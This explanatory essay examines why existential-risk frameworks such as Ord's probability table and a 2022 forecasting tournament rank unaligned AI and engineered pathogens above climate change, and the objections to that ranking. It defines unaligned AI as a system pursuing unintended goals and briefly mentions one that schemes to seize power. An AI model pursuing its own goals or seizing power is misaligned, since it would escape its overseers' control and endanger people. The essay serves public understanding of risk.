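# Why existential-risk frameworks rank engineered pathogens and AI above environmental degradation, and the objections to that ranking

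## What is an existential risk, and how are the risks ranked?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. Philosophers, scientists and forecasters have studied these risks together since about the turn of the century, comparing hazards as different as asteroid impacts, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They usually rank AI and engineered pathogens (disease-causing organisms deliberately altered or built by people) highest, and far above environmental degradation, which means climate change, biodiversity loss, pollution and resource depletion taken together.

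These researchers rank hazards by the chance that each one leads to a single, very narrow kind of outcome, defined below, rather than by how much harm it is doing or will probably do. This partly explains why they place engineered pathogens and AI above environmental degradation. Many people find that order odd because the climate is already warming and species are already disappearing, while an AI system able to wipe out humanity is, so far as anyone knows, still hypothetical.

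### The definition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term "existential risk" its current sense in *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts risks by scope and intensity. A risk's scope can be personal, local or global. Its intensity is "endurable" if people can recover from the harm or at least find ways to live with it, and "terminal" if the harm kills or permanently cripples them. A recession in one country is local and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal, so a bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

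Environmental harms mostly fell outside that category from the start. Bostrom classed damage to the ozone layer, threats to biodiversity and moderate global warming as endurable. He added that endurable does not mean acceptable, and he put a conventional world war and a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade in the same category. He also listed eleven ways intelligent life on Earth might go extinct, roughly from most to least probable. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, by which he meant self-replicating machines the size of bacteria, came first and nuclear war second. A badly programmed superintelligence was fourth, a genetically engineered pathogen fifth, and runaway global warming last. He left out loss of biodiversity and air pollution because he thought them too unlikely to cause human extinction. He offered the order only as a basis for discussion.

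Bostrom did put resource depletion and ecological destruction first on one list, which covered futures in which people survive but never regain today's level of technology or never get past it. He worried that some other disaster might destroy modern technology after people had already used up the most accessible coal, oil and ores, leaving the survivors unable to rebuild. But he judged this whole class of outcomes much less probable than sudden extinction.

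Eleven years later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) tightened the wording to "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life", or a drastic and lasting loss of the good future that life might have had. The philosopher Greaves explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* why the word "premature" is needed: humanity will eventually go extinct whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, and an extinction that comes as late as physics allows is not a catastrophe in any sense that could guide a decision.

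The version in widest use today comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defines existential risks as "risks that threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and he has three outcomes in mind:

- **Extinction.** No humans are left alive.
- **Unrecoverable collapse.** Civilisation breaks down across the globe and the survivors never rebuild it.
- **A permanently bad future.** People survive, perhaps with advanced technology, but in a terrible social order with no way out. A worldwide totalitarian regime that nobody can ever overthrow is the usual example.

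Ord explicitly excludes from existential risks "new dark ages for humanity or the natural world", which would be dreadful but temporary.

Environmental degradation can in principle be an existential risk, but only if it could do permanent harm to humanity as a whole. Bostrom describes a future in which a small population survives in misery within a wrecked ecosystem, with great technological powers unused, and says that this would be an existential catastrophe if nobody ever reversed it. Killing a great many people or species does not by itself meet the definition.

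### Global catastrophic risk, and the arithmetic of survivors

A wider term, global catastrophic risk, also covers very large worldwide losses that humanity could survive. It has no agreed threshold, but writers often set one at the death of 10% or 25% of the world's population, which is 820 million or about 2 billion of the 8.2 billion people alive. Either would be far worse than any catastrophe of the twentieth century. Bostrom points out that the two world wars, the Spanish flu and the Holocaust barely show up on a graph of world population.

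A disaster that killed 99% of the world's 8.2 billion people would leave 82 million alive, about as many as live in Germany today. One that killed 99.99% would leave about 820,000. Neither would be an extinction. Whether either would be an existential catastrophe depends on what the survivors and their descendants managed to do afterwards.

Eighty-two million people scattered in small bands across ruined continents would be much worse off than 82 million Germans with a power grid, and we can't tell much from their number alone about whether they could feed themselves through the first winter. Still, the arithmetic shows how hard it is for a hazard to cause extinction directly. It would have to reach even the last few hundred thousand people, including those on remote islands, in submarines and in places with little outside contact. A hazard that killed billions and then eased off would not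 do this. This matters a great deal for the ranking, because hazards differ much more in their ability to reach the last survivors than in their ability to kill large numbers.

### Parfit's comparison

The standard argument for caring so much about the last 1% of people comes from the British moral philosopher Derek Parfit, in a 1984 passage that Bostrom quotes at length. Parfit asked his readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, though he believed most people think the opposite.

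If only people now alive count, Derek Parfit was wrong to claim that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war. With today's population, the 99% war would kill about 8.1 billion people and extinction would kill another 82 million, so the first loss is 99 times the second.

Parfit was concerned with the future that would be lost if a war killed everyone. Civilisation is a few thousand years old, and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, so if some people survive and rebuild, nearly all of human history is still to come.

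Bostrom estimated how many future lives extinction would prevent by supposing that a billion people at a time can live sustainably on Earth for a billion years. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each. The 8.1 billion deaths in the war that kills 99% of people are less than a millionth of that total. He regards 10¹⁶ as conservative because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. Including those raises his estimates to numbers like 10⁵², and it is hard to know how to use numbers that large.

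A reduction in existential risk of one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is far too small for anyone to measure. Multiplied by even the conservative figure of 10¹⁶ lives, it would be worth as much, in expectation, as saving 10⁸, or a hundred million, people. From this Bostrom drew a rule of thumb he called "maxipok": maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He did not think the rule absolute, since there are other moral ends. But someone who follows it mainly needs to know how likely a hazard is to cause an existential catastrophe, so a table of these probabilities becomes the natural way to compare climate change with AI.

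The reasoning depends on Bostrom's assumptions that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that it makes no difference when a life takes place or whether the person already exists. Many philosophers reject at least one of these, and whether the ranking holds without them is discussed later. Bostrom argues that other moral outlooks also support preventing extinction. For instance, people might owe loyalty to the shared human project or have a duty to pass on what earlier generations left them. But these outlooks don't necessarily make extinction a million times worse than a war that kills 99% of people.

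The argument also assumes that the survivors of the 99% war would recover. If they never did, the war would forfeit nearly the same future as extinction, and the great difference Parfit saw between the two would nearly disappear. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that it was "not completely certain" that civilisation would arise again. By 2013 he leaned towards recovery, saying that one might expect rebuilding even after a complete collapse, and that anyone who proposes a permanent collapse needs to explain why recovery would not happen. He may well be right, but nobody has ever observed the collapse of a global civilisation, and the low ranking of environmental hazards depends in good part on this judgment.

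### Ord's table

The best-known ranking is a table in *The Precipice*, in which Ord gives his own estimate of the chance that each hazard causes an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. Aird (2020), working with the research group Convergence Analysis, copied the estimates into a public database. The full list is below, with the estimates converted to percentages.

| Source of risk | Chance of existential catastrophe in 100 years | As a percentage |
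|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| **All natural risks** | **1 in 10,000** | **0.01%** |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
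| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | about 3% |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 | about 3% |
| Other risks from human activity | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| **All risks from human activity** | **1 in 6** | **about 17%** |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** | **about 17%** |

"Unaligned AI" means a highly capable AI system that pursues goals its makers did not intend. "Other environmental damage" covers biodiversity loss, overpopulation and the exhaustion of critical resources. "Other risks from human activity" includes nanotechnology, dystopian regimes and extreme scientific experiments.

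The estimated risk from unaligned AI is 100 times the risk from climate change, and the risk from engineered pandemics is about 33 times as high. The separate estimates add up to 19%, or to 18% (about 1 in 5.6) if the risks are treated as independent, which is consistent with the overall estimate of 1 in 6. AI alone accounts for more than half of that total, while climate change and other environmental damage together account for about 1% of it.

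In an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), published as *#72* of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ord said that a period with a total risk of 1 in 6 per century could last only a handful of centuries. The arithmetic supports this, since at a constant 1 in 6, the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe for four centuries is a little under one half.

Ord asks readers not to treat his individual estimates as precise or completely objective. He intends them to show the right order of magnitude, and says each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". Errors of that size would still leave engineered pandemics and AI ranked above climate change. Tripling the figure for climate change gives 0.3%, while cutting the other two to a third gives about 1.1% for engineered pandemics and 3.3% for AI.

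It does not hold up under errors much larger than that, and larger ones are quite possible. Aird, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020), found a factor of 3 surprisingly confident for a subject like this, and suspected that even after years of research people may be unsure how many zeros belong on the end. If the climate figure were ten times too low and the pandemic figure ten times too high, climate change would come out ahead, at 1% against 0.3%. Aird also noticed that the uncertainty is lopsided. A risk that already stands at 1 in 10 cannot turn out to be a hundred times higher, but it could easily turn out to be a hundred times lower. This gives the figure for AI much further to fall than to rise. (On "other environmental damage" his hunch went the other way from that of most critics: he tentatively thought 1 in 1,000 too high, while admitting that he had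 no real argument.)

### Low is not zero

Ord counts climate change as an existential risk, although readers of this literature sometimes conclude that it isn't one. He puts the risk at 1 in 1,000, level with nuclear war, which hardly anyone dismisses, and ten times higher than the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars combined. It would still be five times higher if natural pandemics, which he counts separately, were added to that group. If the catastrophe were extinction, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 8.2 billion people would be an expected loss of 8.2 million lives, not counting future generations or the harm that warming does short of extinction. When writers in this field call climate change "non-existential", they are using shorthand for a low direct risk.

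Direct risk is the chance that a hazard itself causes the existential catastrophe. An existential risk factor raises the chance of an existential catastrophe from other causes, as a warming climate might if it made war between great powers more likely. The table covers only direct risk, so it does not show how much risk environmental degradation adds indirectly.

Nuclear war shows how a dreadful and fairly likely event can pose a small direct existential risk. According to the breakdown recorded by Aird, Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next century at about 5%, and the chance that such a war would end human potential at about 2%, which together give a risk of 1 in 1,000. Almost all such wars would be among the worst events in history, but the estimate excludes them because Ord expects humanity to recover from them.

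The same few hazards appear in public statements. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence signed by hundreds of people, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement calls for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". It does not mention climate change or any other environmental risk. This omission is weak evidence that the signatories ranked environmental risks lower, because the hazards were listed only as examples, without probabilities, and one signatory, Bill McKibben, has spent decades campaigning on climate change. The choice of examples also does not follow Ord's estimates, since he gives nuclear war and climate change the same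 odds.

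## Where do the probabilities come from, and do forecasters agree?

Published estimates of existential risk rest on very different kinds of evidence. Some start from a count of past events, some from a model of how a disaster would unfold, and others from surveys of experts or the judgement of a single well-read author. Most estimates, including the ones in Ord's table, mix these methods. Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox evaluated methods like these in 2020.

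Counting past events works best for natural hazards. Astronomers have tracked about 95% of the asteroids more than a kilometre across that could threaten the Earth, and the chance that one of that size hits in the next century is about 1 in 120,000. Ord gives asteroids and comets a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so he in effect assumes that roughly one such impact in eight would cause one, a fraction that doesn't come from counting. Supervolcanoes are harder, because estimates of how often an eruption as large as Toba's (in Indonesia, 74,000 years ago) occurs range from once in 60,000 years to once in 6 million. Records of natural pandemics go back centuries, but air travel and modern medicine have changed the conditions so much that Ord has to adjust the record by judgement. Humanity's long survival also limits how large the natural risks can be, as a later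 section explains.

Full-scale nuclear war and extreme warming have never happened in a world like today's, so researchers use models to estimate effects such as how much soot would rise from burning cities or how far crops would fail. Modelling teams disagree about these effects. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than 5 billion people could die from a war between the United States and Russia, while Jon Reisner and colleagues had predicted in 2019 that nuclear fires would put less soot into the upper atmosphere, with milder effects. Neither result shows whether the survivors would rebuild. Ord's estimates for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage rely on his own judgement of how likely a disaster is to lead to permanent loss.

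The remaining categories are engineered pandemics, unaligned AI, unforeseen risks and other risks from human activity. None has a past case of the catastrophe itself or an accepted model of the whole path to it, so the estimates rest almost entirely on Ord's judgement. These four categories make up about 98% of the sum of his separate estimates, which means the highest-ranked hazards have the least data. This doesn't show that the figures are too high, since a new danger always lacks a record, but someone with the same facts and different intuitions could reach a vastly different total.

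Ord's largest estimate, 1 in 10 for "unaligned AI", is also ambiguous because he never says precisely what the term covers, as Aird pointed out in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*. It might mean only a system that schemes to seize power. It might also include one that tries to follow instructions but makes a catastrophic mistake, one that faithfully serves a tyrant, or one that has no aims of its own but upsets the balance between nuclear powers. If Ord meant only some of these, the total risk from AI could be higher than 1 in 10.

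### Surveys of experts

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed people who worked on global catastrophic risks, and arrived at a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100. Most of that risk came from technologies still to be developed. Respondents gave superintelligent AI a 5% chance of killing at least a billion people and the same chance of causing extinction, so they seem to have thought that an AI capable of killing a billion people would probably kill everyone. The survey was informal and left out several hazards that Ord later covered.

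Katja Grace and colleagues published a much larger survey in 2024, of 2,778 researchers who had published on AI. Between 37.8% and 51.4% of them, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad. The survey is good evidence that worry about extinction is common among people who build these systems, but much weaker evidence about the probability itself, because knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone good at forecasting what society will do with it. It also covered only AI, so it can't support a ranking of hazards.

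### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most thorough attempt to get comparable numbers for several hazards is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the tournament's two groups as experts in fields relevant to existential risk and superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. The superforecasters had earned that record on questions that resolved within about two years. The tournament had 169 participants, roughly half from each group.

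Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters then discussed the questions with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and everyone could revise their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, they showed each team the other teams' forecasts and reasoning. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the process, according to Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*.

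Forecasters can't be rewarded after the fact for correctly predicting human extinction, so the organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve in 2024 and 2030, and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. For later dates they used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predict what other superforecasters and experts will say and earn more for being right. The hope is that people who understand the opposing view well enough to predict it have also weighed it properly. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a commentary on the results, considers whether the lack of a reward for predicting extinction could have lowered the estimates. It concludes that this probably mattered little, partly because if humanity survives to 2100, a forecast of 3% will score almost as well as one of 0.4%.

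The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction as a world population below 5,000, which would require the death of about 99.99994% of people. The table gives each group's median forecast for 2100, from the summary by Rose Hadshar and the Institute and from the tournament tables that Clancy reproduces. The last column divides the extinction figure by the catastrophe figure. This ratio is only a rough guide to how often forecasters thought a catastrophe would end in extinction, because the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on the other.

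| Hazard | Group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.85% | 0.01% | 1.2% |
| Engineered pathogens | Biosecurity experts | 4% | 1% | 25% |
| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Natural pathogens | Biosecurity experts | 1.5% | 0.01% | 0.7% |
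| Nuclear war | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Asteroids, eruptions and other non-human causes | Superforecasters | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |
| All causes | Superforecasters | 9.05% | 1% | 11% |
| All causes | Experts | 20% | 6% | 30% |

Both groups ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction. Superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, and they ranked AI higher for extinction only because they thought an AI catastrophe was far more likely to end in extinction. The superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk from all causes is about a seventeenth of Ord's 1 in 6. Some of that gap exists because Ord also counts unrecoverable collapse and permanently bad futures, and looks about twenty years further ahead.

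Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of argument. They think this is better explained by participants seeking support for their existing beliefs, once the facts were less likely to prove them wrong, than by participants carefully weighing evidence. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

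Another possible explanation is that the tournament's four months of debate were a weaker test of persuasion than they sound. Astral Codex Ten quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was worried about AI. He thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions, and he did not notice anyone in his part of the tournament with substantial expertise in machine learning. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, another participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the details in the meantime.

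The disagreement about AI was also only partly about whether powerful AI would arrive. In a follow-up survey, the organisers asked people to suppose that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can generally replace human labour, existed by 2070. According to Hadshar, the superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. This narrows the gap between the groups only from about ninefold to sixfold, so most of it must come from what they expected such systems to do. Both groups still gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 between the risks.

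### Engineered pathogens: from catastrophe to extinction

The two groups disagree more about engineered pathogens than about AI, and the ratio between their pathogen forecasts grows with the severity of the outcome. Clancy reports that tournament participants also forecast the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years. The medians for 2100 were 4% among superforecasters and 10.25% among biosecurity experts, a ratio of about 2.6. For a pathogen that kills more than 10%, the medians were 0.85% and 4%, a ratio of 4.7. For extinction, they were 0.01% and 1%, a ratio of 100.

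Most of that hundredfold difference appears in the last step. The experts' figures imply that about one in four engineered catastrophes would go on to reduce humanity below 5,000 people, while the superforecasters' imply about one in 85. Those rates differ by a factor of roughly 21, and the remaining factor of 4.7 comes from disagreement about whether the catastrophe happens at all. Whether engineered pathogens belong near the top of the ranking therefore depends mostly on whether a terrible pandemic could reach the last few thousand people, and much less on how frequent such pandemics will be.

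The superforecasters' answer seems closer to what one would expect of an ordinary outbreak, which would have trouble reaching every remote island. The experts' ratio of one in four makes more sense if they were mainly imagining a deliberate attack with pathogens built to kill everyone. But neither figure deserves much confidence. The tournament had at most 14 biosecurity experts, so their median depends on a couple of answers in the middle. The organisers also left the questions on engineered catastrophe and extinction out of the main tournament, because their funders worried that discussing them might spread dangerous ideas. Participants instead answered these questions in surveys, without the rounds of team debate. The superforecasters' median for extinction from engineered pathogens fell from 0.1% before the tournament to 0.01% afterwards, while the experts' stayed at 1%.

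### Nuclear war and the missing line for climate change

Superforecasters ranked nuclear war above engineered pathogens for both catastrophe (4% against 0.85%) and extinction (0.074% against 0.01%). Ord reverses the order, rating engineered pandemics about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war. The superforecasters' order for extinction is not very secure, since their earlier figure of 0.1% for engineered pathogens would have put pathogens slightly ahead. Experts seem to share Ord's order but put the two risks much closer together. Their median for extinction was 1% for engineered pathogens and, according to a reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, 0.55% for nuclear war.

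Climate change has no line in the table because the tournament does not appear to have asked how likely it is to cause extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute names nuclear weapons, biological risks and AI as the global risks it asked about, and the extinction forecasts that Hadshar collects include none for climate. Participants did answer questions about climate, but the ones the Institute has described were about topics such as global temperature and the cost of clean energy.

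A climate figure can't be worked out by subtraction from the tournament's other forecasts, because medians of separate questions don't have to add up. The superforecasters' separate extinction forecasts total about 0.47%, and their forecast for all causes is 1%, which leaves 0.53% for everything else. Taken at face value, that would make the remaining causes together more dangerous than AI, which hardly anyone in the tournament is likely to have believed. The tournament supports ranking AI above nuclear war for extinction and gives conflicting evidence on engineered pathogens, but it does not test the claim that environmental degradation belongs below all three.

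### Anchoring, precision and who took part

Ord's numbers may have influenced later ones. Aird warned in 2020 that people might anchor on them, starting from Ord's figures and adjusting too little, because no other single source covered nearly as many hazards. The 2008 survey is somewhat reassuring because its 19% is close to Ord's total and came twelve years earlier. But as Aird also recognised, agreement within a small field may still reflect shared assumptions. Bostrom helped to run that survey and wrote the definition that Ord adapted. The superforecasters are better evidence against anchoring because their estimates were far from Ord's.

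The format of a question can affect estimates more than any particular book does. In a survey of the public connected with the tournament, asking about extinction in odds ("1 in so many") rather than percentages lowered the estimates by a factor of about a million. When a reader raised this under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, an employee replied that superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities and that most experts already had settled views, so the effect on both groups was probably smaller. That sounds right, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still be a factor of a thousand, which is larger than any difference between the hazards at the top of the ranking.

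A number like 0.074% also looks far more exact than it is. The published 95% interval for the superforecasters' all-cause extinction figure is only 0.55% to 1.23%, and the experts' is 3.41% to 10%. These intervals describe how much the median might move with a different sample of similar people, not how wrong the whole group might be. Clancy reports a much wider spread within the groups. The fifth of superforecasters who were best at predicting other people's answers put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the corresponding figures were 1.1% and 32%.

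The experts were not a random sample of their professions, either. About 42% of them had been to a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which existential risk is a major concern, compared with 9% of superforecasters. And 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject. (Both sets of figures come from comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement.)

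Clancy suspects that the experts are generally too pessimistic. The third of participants most worried about AI put the chance of a natural catastrophe, such as an asteroid strike or a huge eruption, at 0.14% by 2100, while the least worried third put it at 0.01%. Views about AI should have little bearing on asteroids, so the gap suggests that some people give higher numbers for every disaster. Pessimists may choose to study catastrophes, whereas a superforecaster who is too optimistic should eventually score worse. Clancy also cites an earlier exercise in which experts estimated the chances of biological attacks by various groups between 2013 and 2022. Their median estimates added up to 2.75 attacks, but apparently only one occurred. He puts the chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth than the experts at about three in four.

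The superforecasters' advantage in predicting other participants is weaker evidence than it looks. As Hadshar points out, it came from predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. The superforecasters were no better than the experts at predicting experts. The correction forecasters get from losing points on questions about elections and exchange rates may also not carry over to events that have never happened.

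### The forecasters' record so far

By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual superforecasters and experts did not beat two simple rules, which were to assume that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. These rules were hard to beat because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The median of everyone's answers was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

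Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than experts. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts were again further off.

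Some increase in the superforecasters' estimate for AI extinction seems reasonable, because they made their forecasts before the release of ChatGPT. Over roughly the following year, the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, rose from 6% to 15%, according to Astral Codex Ten. But when the organisers went back to a few of the tournament's forecasters in May 2023, most did not want to change their answers. Faster progress mainly affects when powerful AI arrives, and even assuming it would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters had put the chance of extinction by 2100 at no more than 1%.

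The Forecasting Research Institute wanted to learn whether people who are right about the near future hold different views about the distant one. So far, accuracy on the resolved questions has shown almost no correlation with estimates of any of the long-run risks. This undercuts Clancy's preference for the superforecasters, which he stated before these results, but gives no reason to prefer the experts. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

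## Why is climate change placed low?

The forecasting tournament had no question on how likely climate change is to cause extinction, so the case for ranking it low depends on arguments about how warming could kill everyone. In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord divides the problem into how much carbon people emit, how much warming the carbon produces, and how much damage the warming does. He thinks the outlook on emissions and warming has improved since he wrote *The Precipice* and concludes that climate risk has fallen, but he gives no new number to replace his earlier estimate of 1 in 1,000.

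### How much carbon will people emit?

Climate scientists use a standard set of scenarios called Representative Concentration Pathways, or RCPs, in which a higher number means a stronger greenhouse effect in 2100. Many of the most dire predictions assume RCP8.5, the highest of the original four. By 2024 Ord thought it clear that the world was instead heading somewhere between the two lowest. Most of the existential risk comes from the worst cases, so making them less likely lowers that risk even if the likely outcome is still bad.

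The researcher John Halstead had reached a similar view in *Climate change and longtermism* (2022), a book-length report that focuses mainly on how climate change affects the very long-term future. He put the most likely warming under current policy at about 2.7 °C above pre-industrial levels, where 4 °C had once seemed likely. He put the chance of more than 6 °C, which had once seemed to be above 10%, at well below 1%.

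Halstead also lowered the estimate of how much carbon people could burn. Some earlier work assumed that 5 or even 10 trillion tonnes of carbon remained in fossil fuels, but estimates of what people could extract range from 1 to 3 trillion. Burning all of it would most likely cause 7 °C of warming, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9.5 °C. He found it hard to think of a plausible way for this to happen, since coal mining would have to improve greatly while progress in clean energy slowed dramatically.

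More recent assessments also find the worst path unlikely, but the outlook has stopped improving. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) projected 2.8 °C of warming this century under current policies, down from 3.1 °C a year earlier, though 0.1 °C of that drop came from a change of method. The 2026 edition repeats the 2.8 °C figure and projects that temperatures will keep rising after 2100, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). Emissions fell by about 0.1 billion tonnes from 2024 to 2025, out of 58.4 billion, which is too little to show whether they have peaked.

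The 2026 edition projects 2.6 °C of warming if countries fully carry out their pledges, up from 2.3 to 2.5 °C in the previous edition. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) reports that the outlook worsened because the United States left the Paris climate agreement and researchers revised past emissions upwards. *ONZ bije na alarm* (2026), from the Polish news site Geekweek, also gives a 10% chance of more than 3.4 °C. Halstead's full report put the chance of more than 3.5 °C under current policy at 5%, according to an online *Summary of John Halstead’s Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change*. If Geekweek's figure is right, high warming is somewhat more likely than Halstead thought, but 3.4 °C is still far below the temperatures that worry people who study extinction.

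Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse, is less willing to rule out very high emissions. In *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* (2023), he points out that total emissions so far have followed RCP8.5 more closely than any other scenario. That is weak evidence about the future, because the scenarios differ much more later in the century. He also cites a study that used high but plausible rates of economic growth and found a chance of more than 35% that emissions would exceed RCP8.5. But he accepts that cheap renewable energy has made that scenario increasingly unlikely. None of nearly 3,000 model projections had solar costs falling by more than 6% a year between 2010 and 2020, but they actually fell by 15% a year. Although that error was welcome, it shows that people can badly misjudge energy use even ten years ahead.

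### How much warming follows?

Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Each further doubling adds roughly the same amount again, which gives a simple formula:

**eventual warming = S × log₂(C / 280)**

Here S is the climate sensitivity in °C, C is the carbon dioxide concentration in parts per million (ppm), and 280 ppm is the pre-industrial concentration. At 700 ppm, C / 280 is 2.5, and log₂(2.5) is about 1.32. A sensitivity of 3 °C therefore gives about 4.0 °C of warming, and 5 °C gives about 6.6 °C.

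| Carbon dioxide | S = 2.5 °C | S = 3 °C | S = 4 °C | S = 5 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 420 ppm | 1.5 °C | 1.8 °C | 2.3 °C | 2.9 °C |
| 560 ppm | 2.5 °C | 3.0 °C | 4.0 °C | 5.0 °C |
| 700 ppm | 3.3 °C | 4.0 °C | 5.3 °C | 6.6 °C |
| 1,300 ppm | 5.5 °C | 6.6 °C | 8.9 °C | 11.1 °C |

The formula leaves out other greenhouse gases and treats sensitivity as constant, although it may rise as the planet gets hotter. It also gives the warming after the oceans have finished heating up, which takes centuries, so the temperature in 2100 would be lower.

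Without feedbacks, a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause only about 1.2 °C of warming. Extra water vapour and changes in cloud cover raise that figure by an uncertain amount. For about forty years, scientists put climate sensitivity, the warming from a doubling, at 1.5 to 4.5 °C, with only a two-thirds chance that the true value was in that range. Ord says that much of the existential risk came from the 1 in 6 chance that it was above 4.5 °C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has since narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4 °C and put the chance that sensitivity is below 5 °C at 95%. Ord explains that this lowers his estimate of the risk without making the world safer, because scientists have only learned that the danger was smaller than they feared. Lower emissions, by contrast, are partly a result of what people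 have done.

The new range makes extreme warming less likely but doesn't rule it out. Kemp writes that a doubling of CO2 would have an 18% chance of causing 4.5 °C or more of warming, which looks too high for the IPCC ranges he also quotes. If the likely range has at least a 66% chance of being right and the rest is split evenly between the two ends, the chance of exceeding its upper limit of 4 °C is at most 17%, and the chance of exceeding 4.5 °C must be lower.

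Kemp's case is better supported when he cites the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman, who estimated about a 10% chance of exceeding 6 °C of warming at 700 ppm. By the formula, that requires a sensitivity above about 4.5 °C, and the IPCC's ranges imply a 5% to 17% chance of that. However, Kemp gives the estimate for the end of this century, while the formula describes warming that would take longer to arrive. The Earth was last that hot about 50 million years ago, long before humans existed.

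Some climate scientists think the IPCC's latest sensitivity range, published in 2021, is too low. James Hansen and colleagues argued in 2025 for a sensitivity of about 4.5 °C. If they are right, the expected warming at 700 ppm would be about 6 °C, and most of the improvement Ord described would disappear. A high sensitivity is much less dangerous if concentrations stay well below 700 ppm, so the low ranking now depends more on emissions than on the narrower sensitivity range.

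### Could warming make the whole Earth unlivable?

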